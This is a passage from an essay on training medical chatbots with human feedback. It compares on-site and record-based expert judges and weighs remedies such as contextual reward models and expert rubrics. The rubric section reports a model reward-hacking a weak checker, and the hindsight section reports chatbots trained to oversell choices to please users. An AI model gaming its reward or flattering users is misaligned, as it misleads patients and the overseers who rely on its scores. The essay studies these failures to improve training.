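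Leaving out ties, the academics favoured the assisted plan in about 73% of their judgments of the 59 patients, and the on-site physicians in about 46%. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these shares into the following gaps:

> academic reviewers: ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.0 in favour of the assisted plan
> on-site physicians: ln(0.46 / 0.54) ≈ −0.2, slightly in favour of the unassisted plan

A reward model would be trained without labels showing which plan was assisted, and would learn which features of the text winning plans share. From the academics' votes, it would probably learn to score a plan higher for dealing with raised blood pressure, even when the patient came about something else. A chatbot trained on this reward would bring up blood pressure more often. A reward based on the on-site physicians' votes would encourage this much less. With only 59 cases, neither group's votes would be enough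 to train a useful model, but in a larger collection with the same pattern, the two groups' votes would steer the chatbot in different directions.

The on-site votes would also be harder to learn from. A physician might reject a plan because the patient seemed unlikely to take the tablets. If nobody wrote that down, the reason for the vote is missing from the text, and similar texts can end up with opposite labels. The academics based their votes on documents that a developer could give to the model in full.

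Developers often check a reward model by how well it predicts votes left out of its training. The academics' labels would probably look better on that test, whether or not their judgments were better for patients. The on-site physicians' labels would look noisy because they reflect information missing from the record, and a developer might discard them as a result.

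## Is the expert on the spot a better judge?

A developer might be right to discard the on-site physicians' votes as noise. A physician may mark a plan down because the day has been long or the patient was rude, which makes the vote worse. A reward model can't use even a good reason if nobody wrote it down. Experts who read a standard record all see the same facts, and a patient's accent or clothes can't sway them. In the painkiller example, raters who had read only the prompt provided better training data than raters who knew the patient.

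Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about the similar question of whether an expert who studies a person can predict that person's behavior more accurately than a formula that uses a few recorded facts.

### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the question in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared clinical prediction, in which a specialist weighs the facts informally, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule turns them into a forecast based on what happened in similar cases. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. Meehl thought open-ended questions still needed a clinician. His findings therefore bear more on how experts choose between two medical answers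 than on how they write one.

The earliest study Meehl found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner in Illinois one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. He predicted that those with at least ten points would keep to the terms of their parole, and compared his predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists:

| Who predicted | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
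|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the points gave a prediction for everyone.

Later reviews found the same pattern. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) summarises a meta-analysis of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000). The formula was more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. Some of the formulas' largest leads were in diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, which Recht also cites, formulas did better in 52% and experts in 10%.

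In the 20 or so studies that Meehl reviewed, the formulas used only some of the facts the experts had, but they were more accurate than the experts in almost every study.

Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent. Goldberg (1970) asked 29 clinicians to decide from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's verdicts from the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because each formula consistently weighed the scales the way its clinician usually did.

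A reward model imitates its raters in a similar way, so it may judge better than they do. But Goldberg's clinicians saw only the test results, so his formulas had access to all the information the clinicians had about the patients. If a developer imitated physicians who had examined their patients, the same procedure would remove both the physicians' lapses and the observations they hadn't recorded.

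Meeting someone can also make an expert more confident without making them more accurate. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview. He felt he had come to know each candidate, but results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Even after learning this, he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Impressions can also be unfair. Kahneman and Klein report that loan decisions became fairer when lenders replaced their officers' impressions with formulas, because gender and race no longer improperly influenced the decisions.

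### The broken leg

Meehl also made the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula gives a 90% chance that he will go this week. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Similarly, the man with the broken elbow could not use his other hand, which was a good reason to reconsider a decision that looked right on paper.

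Meehl accepted that experts can notice such facts. But he wanted to know how often they are right when they claim a case is different, and he thought the only way to find out was to count.

Recht shows why a formula is so hard to beat without a broken leg. Take a group of patients whose records are identical, and let q be the share who will get worse. A forecaster who knows only the record has to give them all the same probability, p. One common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the patient gets worse and 0 otherwise. For this group:

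> average penalty = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The penalty is lowest when p = q. The best forecast is therefore the rate for the whole group, which we can learn from past cases if the future resembles the past. With other penalties, the best forecast may be different, but it still depends only on q and the penalty.

An expert who examines the patients can do better or worse than this. In an invented example, 20 out of 100 patients with identical records will get worse. The expert picks out ten who seem certain to get worse and accepts the formula's 20% for the others:

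| Forecast | How many of the ten get worse | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for everyone | – | 0.160 |
| 100% for the ten, 20% for the rest | 10 | 0.096 |
| The same | 6 | 0.160 |
| The same | 2, as expected by chance | 0.224 |

The expert improves on the formula only by being right about more than six of the ten.

For yes-or-no predictions, Grove's results also give a rough idea of how often experts are wrong when they disagree with a formula. Only the disagreements affect which is more accurate, and in each of them exactly one is right. So if the formula is more accurate overall, the expert must have been wrong in most of the disagreements. The formula was more accurate in nearly half of the 136 studies, though this reasoning applies only to those with yes-or-no predictions. This is only indirect evidence about deliberate overrides, because an expert who sees the formula's answer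 first may depart from it less often, or for better reasons.

Counting errors is also not enough when some errors do far more harm than others. Doctors' gut feelings that a child was seriously ill produced 22 false alarms for every missed case they could have caught, but that many false alarms may be acceptable if they help find one dangerously ill child.

Recht's broader objection, which he calls metrical determinism, is that whoever chooses the score has already decided which method will win. Formulas win when the score is an average over many people, but a patient cares more about their own result than about the average, and a doctor may consider benefits that the score leaves out. Developers also choose a score when they test a reward model on votes left out of its training. As in the Nigerian example, this choice favours experts who judged from the record.

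Formulas also go out of date. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades, although they lose their accuracy within years.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but found that they mostly agreed. Both think skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of what they learned from earlier cases.

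They agree on two conditions: the situation must contain regular cues, so that what the expert can observe is reliably connected with what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence is not a substitute for either condition, because people feel sure of bad intuitions too.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and identified a range of cues, including some missing from the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. One of the researchers later helped confirm the findings at another hospital and create a training programme for new nurses.

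Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from long experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often suspected that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a fairly regular environment overall but point out that physicians have real skill at some tasks and not at others. The conditions therefore apply to each task separately.

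When an anaesthetist adjusts a dose during an operation, the patient's blood pressure and breathing respond in fairly predictable ways, and a monitor shows within minutes whether the change worked. So if an experienced anaesthetist feels that a patient is about to get into trouble, the team should take it seriously. The anaesthetist's forecast of how clearly the patient will think three months later deserves much less weight, unless the anaesthetist follows patients for that long.

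An emergency doctor deciding whether to send home a patient with chest pain may have good cues but poor feedback. If the patient has a heart attack the following week, the ambulance may go to another hospital, and the doctor hears nothing, just as if the patient had recovered. After twenty years of this, the doctor may be more confident but no more accurate. But the same doctor may be very good at judging who needs oxygen, because the result appears almost at once.

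A newspaper editor gets quick feedback, but it may measure the wrong thing. Readership figures arrive within hours and depend partly on rival stories and the time of day. They also measure attention, so they can teach an editor how to attract readers but not whether people understood the story. But the editor doesn't need intuition to know that the paper explained the background on Tuesday, because anyone can check that.

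According to Kahneman and Klein, experts can be good at noticing when something in a situation doesn't fit, but people are poor at telling which of their own intuitions are sound. An on-site evaluator who says "His other hand doesn't work" gives a reason that a colleague can check and a developer can record. A remark like "I have a bad feeling about this one" is worth following if the conditions for reliable intuition hold, or if someone has counted how often such feelings turn out to be right.

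### Doctors also perform differently on paper

If written cases give a false picture of AI systems, they may give a false picture of doctors as well. Peabody's team tested this by sending trained actors, unannounced, to the clinics of 20 physicians at two US medical centres for veterans. The physicians also responded to written versions of the same eight cases. The researchers scored what the physicians did with the actors, what they wrote in answer to the vignettes, and what their records of the actors' visits showed, using the same criteria each time. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) gives the results, and Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2004), in *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, repeated the test on a larger scale. The 2004 figures come from the university's own account, UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette"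 to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004):

| How the researchers measured care | 20 physicians, 2000 | 116 physicians, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by actors | 76.2% | 73% |
| Vignettes | 71.0% | 68% |
| Medical records | 65.6% | 63% |

The vignettes came within about five points of the actors' reports, and the physicians did slightly better in practice than on the vignettes. The records were the least accurate of the three methods. In a related study by the same team, the records were wrong about the diagnosis 43% of the time. These results favour a well-designed written case over a review of real notes, and the Kenyan reviewers worked from real notes.

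However, the vignettes in the 2004 study involved more than choosing between two finished answers. The physicians "saw" a patient on a computer and worked through the normal stages of a visit, from taking a history to planning treatment. They also knew that actors might visit during the year, which may have made them more careful with every patient. And close averages do not prove that the doctors who do best on vignettes also do best with patients, although Peabody thought vignettes could identify an individual doctor's weaknesses.

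Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues found a much larger gap in rural India. *The know-do gap in quality of health care for childhood diarrhea* (2015) compared how practitioners responded to vignettes and to actors. The share who prescribed a potentially harmful treatment for diarrhoea rose from 20.9% in the vignette to 71.9% with the actors. Practitioners also asked the actors fewer diagnostic questions. The study covered 340 providers in Bihar, according to Science Chronicle's *Why rural children in India die of diarrhoea and pneumonia* (2016). Only 20% of them had medical qualifications, Mohanan said in an interview reported by Scroll.in, so the results may be weak evidence about trained physicians.

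Tuberculosis studies in China and Delhi found a similar gap. Researchers sent actors posing as patients with a suspicious cough to healthcare providers, and some weeks later asked the same providers how they would treat a hypothetical patient with the same symptoms. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that providers said they would order chest X-rays or sputum tests for the hypothetical patient more often than they did for the actors, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. They also gave the actors more unnecessary medicines than they later said they would give.

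The cause may be a queue outside the door, a patient who expects medicine, or the price of a test. Neither ignorance nor a shortage of facts explains it, since the same providers knew what to do when asked about a hypothetical case and could ask questions both there and in practice. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* describes how a member of the survey team plays the patient in the hypothetical case and answers the provider's questions.

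Health workers in Ethiopia also did less than they knew to do. *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* reports that 35.7% had good knowledge of the signs of pneumonia but only 19.8% checked for them. For diarrhoea, the figures were 61.5% and 40.2%.

The gap between written cases and practice therefore affects people as well as AI, though its causes can differ. The providers in Delhi had a patient in front of them and did not use what they knew. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, many participants never gave the chatbot the important facts, and others did not act on its correct suggestions. No group in that experiment described their symptoms to a doctor by text, so we cannot tell from it how much of the loss a human adviser would have avoided.

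The same results weaken the case for treating behaviour on the spot as the standard. Being with real patients gave the Delhi providers more information, but also more reasons to do the wrong thing. A model trained to imitate what they did with those patients would learn to skip tests that they recommended on paper.

### When experts disagree

Doctors can disagree even when they have seen the same things. In Kenya, physicians who rated the same AI answers, or looked for errors in the same records from Penda's clinics, agreed only modestly at best.

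If such disagreement is random, averaging several opinions reduces it. A standard formula, named after the psychologists Spearman and Brown, gives the reliability of an average of k judges when a single judge has a reliability of r:

> reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the agreement between judges (r) is 0.25, roughly the level in the Penda study, the average of four judges has a reliability of 0.57 and the average of nine has 0.75. Averaging is more practical with written records, because a developer can send the same record to nine physicians but can't have all nine examine a feverish child before treatment starts.

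Averaging does not help when all nine lack the same fact. It also can't settle a disagreement about standards, such as how much attention a clinic should give to high blood pressure when a patient comes in for something else.

Some decisions remain difficult even when everyone has the same facts. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) asked six AI models about four hospital decisions on which clinicians are known to differ, five times each. They did not test clinicians. One case was a man with heart failure whose haemoglobin had fallen to 6.9, just below the usual transfusion threshold of 7. Four models usually recommended a transfusion. The other two usually recommended waiting, because he was stable and the extra fluid could strain his heart.

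The models split evenly on whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer, and on whether to discharge a patient whose kidney test results had worsened slightly. Some changed their recommendation in two of the five attempts at the same case. The researchers ran these tests in spring 2025, and newer models may be more consistent, but consistency would not make a recommendation right. A developer could get a stable label for the transfusion case by always applying the threshold, but that would not show whether this man needed blood, which may depend on how he looks and breathes.

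### When should patient outcomes overrule the expert?

The judgment of the expert on the spot should be the standard when the right decision depends on facts that only someone present can find. The expert should be able to name those facts or regularly learn how similar decisions turn out. If the record already contains the relevant facts and experts' judgments vary for no reason they can give, several independent readings of the record are likely to be more reliable than the opinion of one expert on the spot.

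Someone who has talked to the patient is also the better judge of what the patient wants. The young man who asked for surgery and a permanent stoma wanted time away from hospitals to grieve for his son. He could use survival figures to assess the risk, but they could not show that he was wrong to want this.

Many disputes between experts, however, are about what will happen, and patient outcomes should settle those if the evidence is good enough. The outcomes need to matter to patients, occur often enough to compare, and come from groups that were similar at the start. The Kenyan trial followed more than 9,000 patients and still had too few treatment failures to determine whether the tool helped. A single bad result is even weaker evidence, since a good decision can turn out badly.

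Outcomes could resolve the disagreement in Nigeria over blood pressure. Suppose the on-site physicians gave little credit for treating it because they expected patients to stop taking the tablets. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to deal with high blood pressure at the first visit or a later one, then count strokes over the following years. If the first group of clinics had clearly fewer strokes, the physicians should change their view, however well they know their patients. Until someone has such figures for patients like these, both the on-site physicians and the academics are making untested forecasts.

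## Can the missing situation be put back into the training signal?

Even where the expert in the situation judges better, a developer has to get what that expert knew into the reward. Researchers have tried five ways to do this: giving judges more context, making the reward depend on stated context, scoring replies against rubrics that experts write for each conversation, waiting for the consequences before judging, and rewarding whole conversations.

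These remedies address different losses: facts that nobody recorded, facts that the judge did not see, and skills that the material gave nobody a chance to show. An invented case will help to compare them. An adult sends this message to a chatbot:

> Since yesterday I've had a sharp pain on one side of my chest. It's worse when I twist or breathe in. I moved some furniture at the weekend. What should I do?

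The chatbot replies that the pain is probably from a strained muscle and recommends rest and a painkiller. Suppose this reply is right for 98% of the people who send such a message. The other 2% had an operation in the past month, which makes a blood clot in the lung much more likely, and they should go to hospital at once. They don't mention the operation because they see no connection with the pain.

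### Giving the judge more context

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) added invented details to vague prompts. For "Is coffee good for you?", a language model might write the follow-up question "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes". The researchers started with 3,580 prompts from five common test sets. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of them needed more context, and these received an average of about nine follow-up questions each. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important.

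People and AI judges then compared answers from pairs of models. In one version nobody had the extra context, in another only the judges had it, and in a third the models also had it when they wrote their answers. These are the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ties making up the rest:

| Who had the context | People: GPT-4o won | People: Gemini won | AI judges: GPT-4o won | AI judges: Gemini won |
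|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Judges only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Judges and models | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

Context reversed the AI judges' ranking even when the answers stayed the same. Human judges changed their ranking only when the models had also used the context, so people were probably responding to the different answers.

Judges also agreed with one another more often with context. The average share of judges who sided with the majority rose by 3 to 11 percentage points for AI judges and by 3 to 9 points for people, though only the largest increase for people was statistically significant. People still reached only 71–76% with context. Three people choosing between two answers by coin toss would average 75%, or somewhat less if they could also declare a tie, so plenty of disagreement remained.

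The judges explained their choices, and when they had context, the share of their reasons based on style, tone or length fell by 5–7 percentage points. This is useful because clinicians often vote for longer answers.

However, the context describes an imaginary user, so it helps a developer check whether an answer would suit different people but reveals nothing about the person who wrote the prompt. In the chest-pain case, the language model would first have to generate a question about operations. If it then answered "yes" 2% of the time, as real users would, 98% of the judges would still see a patient for whom the home-care reply is right.

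*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) deliberately included people at high risk among the users its AI judge considered. Professionals in health and finance described imaginary clients, some of them highly vulnerable because of illness, debt or isolation. The judge, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of advice from three chatbots on a scale from 1 to 7. Its rating fell from about 5 (safe) for a generic user to about 3 (somewhat unsafe) when it considered the same advice for one of the most vulnerable clients.

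The researchers then included as many as five facts about the client in the prompt, so that the chatbots could adapt their advice. The ratings for the most vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below those for a generic user. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most relevant, rather than those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, made no significant difference. For health questions, the two groups' top-five lists shared 4.5 facts on average.

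That overlap is encouraging, but people may not do what they say they would. Many participants in the experiment by Bean and colleagues left out important symptoms. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the AI judge's ratings against those of human experts. A judge told that someone is ill and isolated might rate almost any advice lower.

A judge must also use the context it is given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 AI judges could decide whether requests were safe. Some requests contained slang or references to events from after July 2024. A short explanation of these made the judges more accurate, and irrelevant explanations did little harm. But the judges seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety went against what they had learned in training. The study did not cover medical advice,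 but if judges behave similarly there, one that has learned to associate lifting furniture with strained muscles might approve the home-care reply even after reading about the operation.

More context therefore helps mainly with facts that somebody recorded but the judge did not see. If a hospital's chatbot had access to the patient's records, the developer could show the judge the record of the operation too.

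### Making the reward depend on context

A judge who knows about the operation can vote correctly, but the reward model also needs that information as input. Otherwise the operation is hidden context, and the majority's votes determine the score. Pitis and colleagues therefore trained a reward model whose score depends on the prompt, the answer and a description of the situation.

They created more than 20,000 examples in which the better answer changes with the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. For a pupil in a nutrition class, the better essay covers vitamins and the history of the dish. For a pupil in a business competition, it covers sales. Without the context, a model can only guess, and every model the researchers tested was right about half the time. With it, they did much better:

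| Model | Context states what matters in the answer | Context describes the user's situation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same reward model, trained on such examples | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The first two models had more trouble when they had to infer what the situation implied. That inference is also the harder part of the chest-pain case, where the context would be "had a knee operation two weeks ago" rather than "prefer the reply that mentions blood clots".

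GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training examples and the test, which may have made the test easy for the trained model. On a test from another team, training raised the model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

The researchers also found that models sometimes ignored the context. They told the models to give poor answers higher ratings, which should have reversed most verdicts. One widely used reward model still chose the answer that people had originally preferred 72% of the time. The trained model did so 52% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 39%.

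Pitis and colleagues show that the error in the difference between two scores cannot exceed the sum of two parts:

> total error ≤ error when judging in the true context + error from assuming the wrong context

Training on examples like the pizza essays reduces the first part but not the second. Even a reward model that accurately scores replies to patients who have had an operation will still rate the home-care reply highly if it treats the patient as not having had one.

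When the context is unknown, a developer can score a reply in each possible context and average the scores according to how likely each context is. This sounds like a cure for the majority problem, but it may not work if the scores come from votes. Suppose experts who know that there was no operation prefer home care to hospital in 95% of their votes, and experts who know that there was one prefer hospital in 99.9%. The Bradley–Terry formula gives gaps of about 2.9 and 6.9, and the average is:

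> 0.98 × 2.9 − 0.02 × 6.9 ≈ 2.7 in favour of home care

The average still favours the dangerous reply, so the developer would also need labels showing how much better one reply is than the other, like those Whitfill and Slocum collected. If the chatbot knows about the operation when it replies, no averaging is needed, and the score for that context correctly favours the reply that recommends hospital.

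Later research has mostly applied the idea to personal taste. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested six reward models and found that a description of the user's values or preferred style improved accuracy by about 12%. Other developers give the reward model a user's earlier votes and let it infer what the user likes.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models learn users' tastes from those votes in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a user's history, so that it described someone with the opposite tastes. About 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models were still using the history, since adding it during training raised one model's accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the topics a user had asked about before.

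Their solution adjusts a small part of the reward model's weights for each user, so that it favours the answers the user chose over the ones they rejected. This improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods. But a patient's votes on earlier answers are unlikely to reveal an operation, because an operation is not a preference. Like extra context for judges, a context-dependent reward works only if somebody has recorded the relevant fact and the model can read it.

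### Scoring replies on expert rubrics

Rubrics let experts say what a reply should contain before anyone votes. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the best-known medical example. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own list of criteria written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model checks whether each reply meets it.

A rubric can give a rare danger a lot of weight, however few patients face it. It can also give credit for asking a question. Here is an invented rubric for the chest-pain message:

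| Criterion | Points available | Home-care reply with a list of warning signs | Reply that only asks about recent operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the most likely cause | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains how to relieve the pain | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Lists symptoms that need emergency care | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Asks about recent operations | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 25 | 15 (60%) | 10 (40%) |

The most important criterion is worth twice as much as any other, but the reply that misses it still scores higher. The highest-scoring strategy is to meet all four criteria in one long reply, but a user might read its advice to rest, feel reassured, and never answer the question at the end.

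*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, limits how far good points can make up for bad ones. Each case has 30 criteria, and a reply that meets fewer than ten scores nothing. This catches replies that are poor overall, but a reply could meet ten other criteria and still miss the operation. To prevent that, the expert would have to mark the question as compulsory.

The expert must also think of the question while reading the conversation, so a rubric can restore credit for asking, but only for questions its author foresaw. The rubric adds no facts about the patient.

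Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 such judgments and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Other physicians had labelled some of the conversations according to whether they were uncertain, and why:

| Type of conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
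| Medical evidence is uncertain | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when they lacked information that someone could have supplied, but no more often when medicine had no clear answer. Among the seven groups of criteria, disagreement was highest (30.0%) for those about seeking context. But the type of uncertainty accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing information would probably not resolve most disagreements.

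Models have improved quickly on HealthBench. OpenAI reports scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. HealthBench Professional is a later version for clinicians' own tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 in a special clinical product scored 59.0 on it, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI built both tests, and The Decoder notes that such scores don't necessarily translate to clinical practice.

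Developers now use these rubrics for training as well as testing. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the physicians' criteria and points as a reward, and keeps the hardest conversations for the final test. *ConRub-Med* (2026) trained a small model on rubrics and raised its score on those hard conversations by 32.68 points, to 38.98. That test also uses a rubric, so the gain shows that the model learned to meet criteria in new conversations, but not that its replies improved in ways the criteria leave out.

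Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such a difference. They trained a small model on medical questions with rubrics, using another model to check the criteria. Then they asked three stronger models to compare its replies with those it had given before training. With the rubric in front of them, these judges preferred the trained model's reply to 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's reply to 78.4%. The judges without the rubric also rated the replies on a scale from 1 to 7:

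| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that an author can easily list what a good reply should include, but not all the ways it could go wrong. About 90% of the points in these rubrics were for including something, and about 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76% and 23%. During training, the replies became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

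These results came from a good checker. With a weaker and cheaper one, the model also learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. By the end of training, all three stronger judges rejected 65% of the criteria newly credited to the model, up from 39% early on. Often the reply had met only half of a criterion. For a criterion such as "asks about operations and long journeys", the checker might give full credit to a reply that asked only about journeys.

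All the judges in this experiment were AI models, which might share the same biases. The researchers trained only one model in each condition and did not follow any patients. Higher rubric scores may not lead to better care, since better-rated records did not clearly mean better outcomes in the trial in Kenya by Agweyu and colleagues.

### Judging advice after the consequences

A rater who approves the home-care reply is predicting that the patient will recover. A calm, confident explanation in the reply can make recovery seem more likely. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A language model simulates what happens after the user follows the advice, and the rater judges the reply after seeing the simulation.

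The researchers tested this approach on chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Ordinary training encouraged the chatbots to make choices sound better than they were, because this satisfied users at the time. When the rater also saw a simulated result, such as a purchase that lacked the promised feature, the trained chatbots served users better, including in tests with people. The researchers' analysis suggests this can help even if the chatbot's own model of the world generates the result, because the rater no longer has to rely on expectations that the advice has shaped.

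In the chest-pain case, a simulated patient might collapse two days after reading the reply, but only if the simulator sometimes invents a patient who recently had an operation. If it does so in 2% of simulations, the other 98% will mostly end well, and the home-care reply will still win nearly all the votes. Hindsight corrects a rater's false hopes about one patient, but to prevent a rare disaster, the developer would again need labels for how bad each result was.

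Real outcomes can reflect facts that nobody recorded. If people with recent operations come to harm after getting the home-care reply, that reply's average outcome gets worse, even if nobody learns about the operations. A judge who reads only the text can't provide that information. But outcomes take time to observe, and rare harms are hard to detect.

Suppose the home-care reply leads to serious harm for one user in 1,000. There is then a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 users is seriously harmed and the reply looks safe. Suppose also that asking about surgery would halve the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a developer would need to follow about 47,000 users for each reply. A popular chatbot might have enough users, but a clinic would not. The harm from a clot may at least appear within days.

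People who are seriously harmed may also be the least likely to report it. Many patients in the earlier Kenyan study did not respond to the follow-up call, and a patient in intensive care is unlikely to answer a chatbot's message.

Doctors' unrecorded reasons can confound a comparison, as in the ibuprofen example, but this is less of a problem with a chatbot that works only from text, because it has no such reasons. If the chatbot sometimes replies differently to similar messages, its developer can compare the people who received the different replies.

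Users' next steps can still distort the result. Some users with a clot may feel so ill that they ignore the home-care reply and go to hospital. The reply then looks safer than it is, because the people it would have harmed did not follow it. Random assignment would fairly compare how the two replies work in practice, but not what happens to people who follow them. It would also be wrong to give some users a reply that experts already believe is dangerous.

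### Rewarding whole conversations

So far, each reply has received its own reward. The question "Have you had an operation recently?" contains no advice, so a rater may well prefer a reply that gives some. The question's value appears only later, when the user says yes and the chatbot changes its recommendation. A reward based on how the whole conversation ends can include credit for asking the question.

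In simple terms, a question is worth asking if:

> chance that the answer changes the advice × benefit of the change > cost of asking

Suppose the delay and annoyance of being asked the question take half a point from each user, and asking it saves the 2% of users who had an operation from a loss of 500 points each. The average benefit is 0.02 × 500 = 10 points per user. Even if only half of those who had an operation mentioned it when asked, the benefit would be 5 points. But a developer who ignored the delay and annoyance could end up with a chatbot that asks 30 questions whenever a user reports a headache.

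*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2025) applies this idea to ambiguous factual questions. Simulated users with different meanings in mind answer the chatbot's clarifying question, and the label depends on whether each user then gets the right answer. Models trained this way did about 5% better than models trained on ordinary labels at giving each user the intended answer. They also became slightly better at judging when they didn't need to ask.

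*CollabLLM* (2025) extends the method to longer tasks by simulating how a conversation might continue after each reply. In a study with 201 people, the trained model increased users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

For medicine, Li, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, divided the quality of a question into parts such as clarity and relevance. They wrote better and worse versions of questions from real exchanges between patients and doctors, then trained models to prefer the better ones. On the researchers' own interactive test, these models made 56.6% fewer diagnostic errors than standard models. The method rewards the question itself rather than the result of the conversation, so it depends on experts' idea of a good question.

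These results support the finding by Breda and colleagues that Fitbit users received more accurate diagnoses when the model led the conversation. Of the five remedies, only this one lets a chatbot discover a new fact about the person it is talking to, so it can help when nobody recorded the operation. It also trains the missing skill.

Its main weakness is the simulated patient. Training requires far more conversations than real patients could provide, so a language model usually plays the user. The simulated patient must have had the operation and mention it only when asked. In the tests by Johri and colleagues, simulated patients sometimes denied having a symptom just because the written case did not cover it. In training, such denials would teach a chatbot that sensible questions are not useful. A chatbot trained only with simulated patients might also not learn to rephrase a question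 that a real person has misunderstood.

A reward for the final diagnosis also does not cover the later loss that Bean and colleagues found between the chatbot's suggestions and the user's own conclusion. To cover that loss, the reward would have to depend on what the user decided to do.

### When nobody recorded the fact and the model cannot ask

Sometimes a chatbot can't ask a patient about past operations, because it is summarising notes from a visit that is already over or because the patient is too ill to reply. Even when it can ask, the patient may answer "no" because they didn't think a minor procedure counted as an operation.

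Like a formula that uses only the record, a model then has no basis for giving different advice to people whose records and messages are identical. Training can at most teach it the reply that is best for the whole group. Real outcomes could show that the home-care reply is too risky on average, but sending everyone to hospital would be unnecessary for 98% of them.

Conditional advice can do better if someone is there to read it. A reply that begins "If you have had an operation in the past month, go to hospital now" lets the reader use a fact that the chatbot doesn't have. But the chatbot or its developer must already know that operations matter, and the reader must know whether they have had one. Conditional advice doesn't help with a sign that only another person would notice, such as blue lips or an unsteady walk.

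The chatbot could then refer the patient to somebody who can examine them. Developers can reward it for making that referral, but not for knowing what that person will find, such as the useless hand of the man with the broken elbow.
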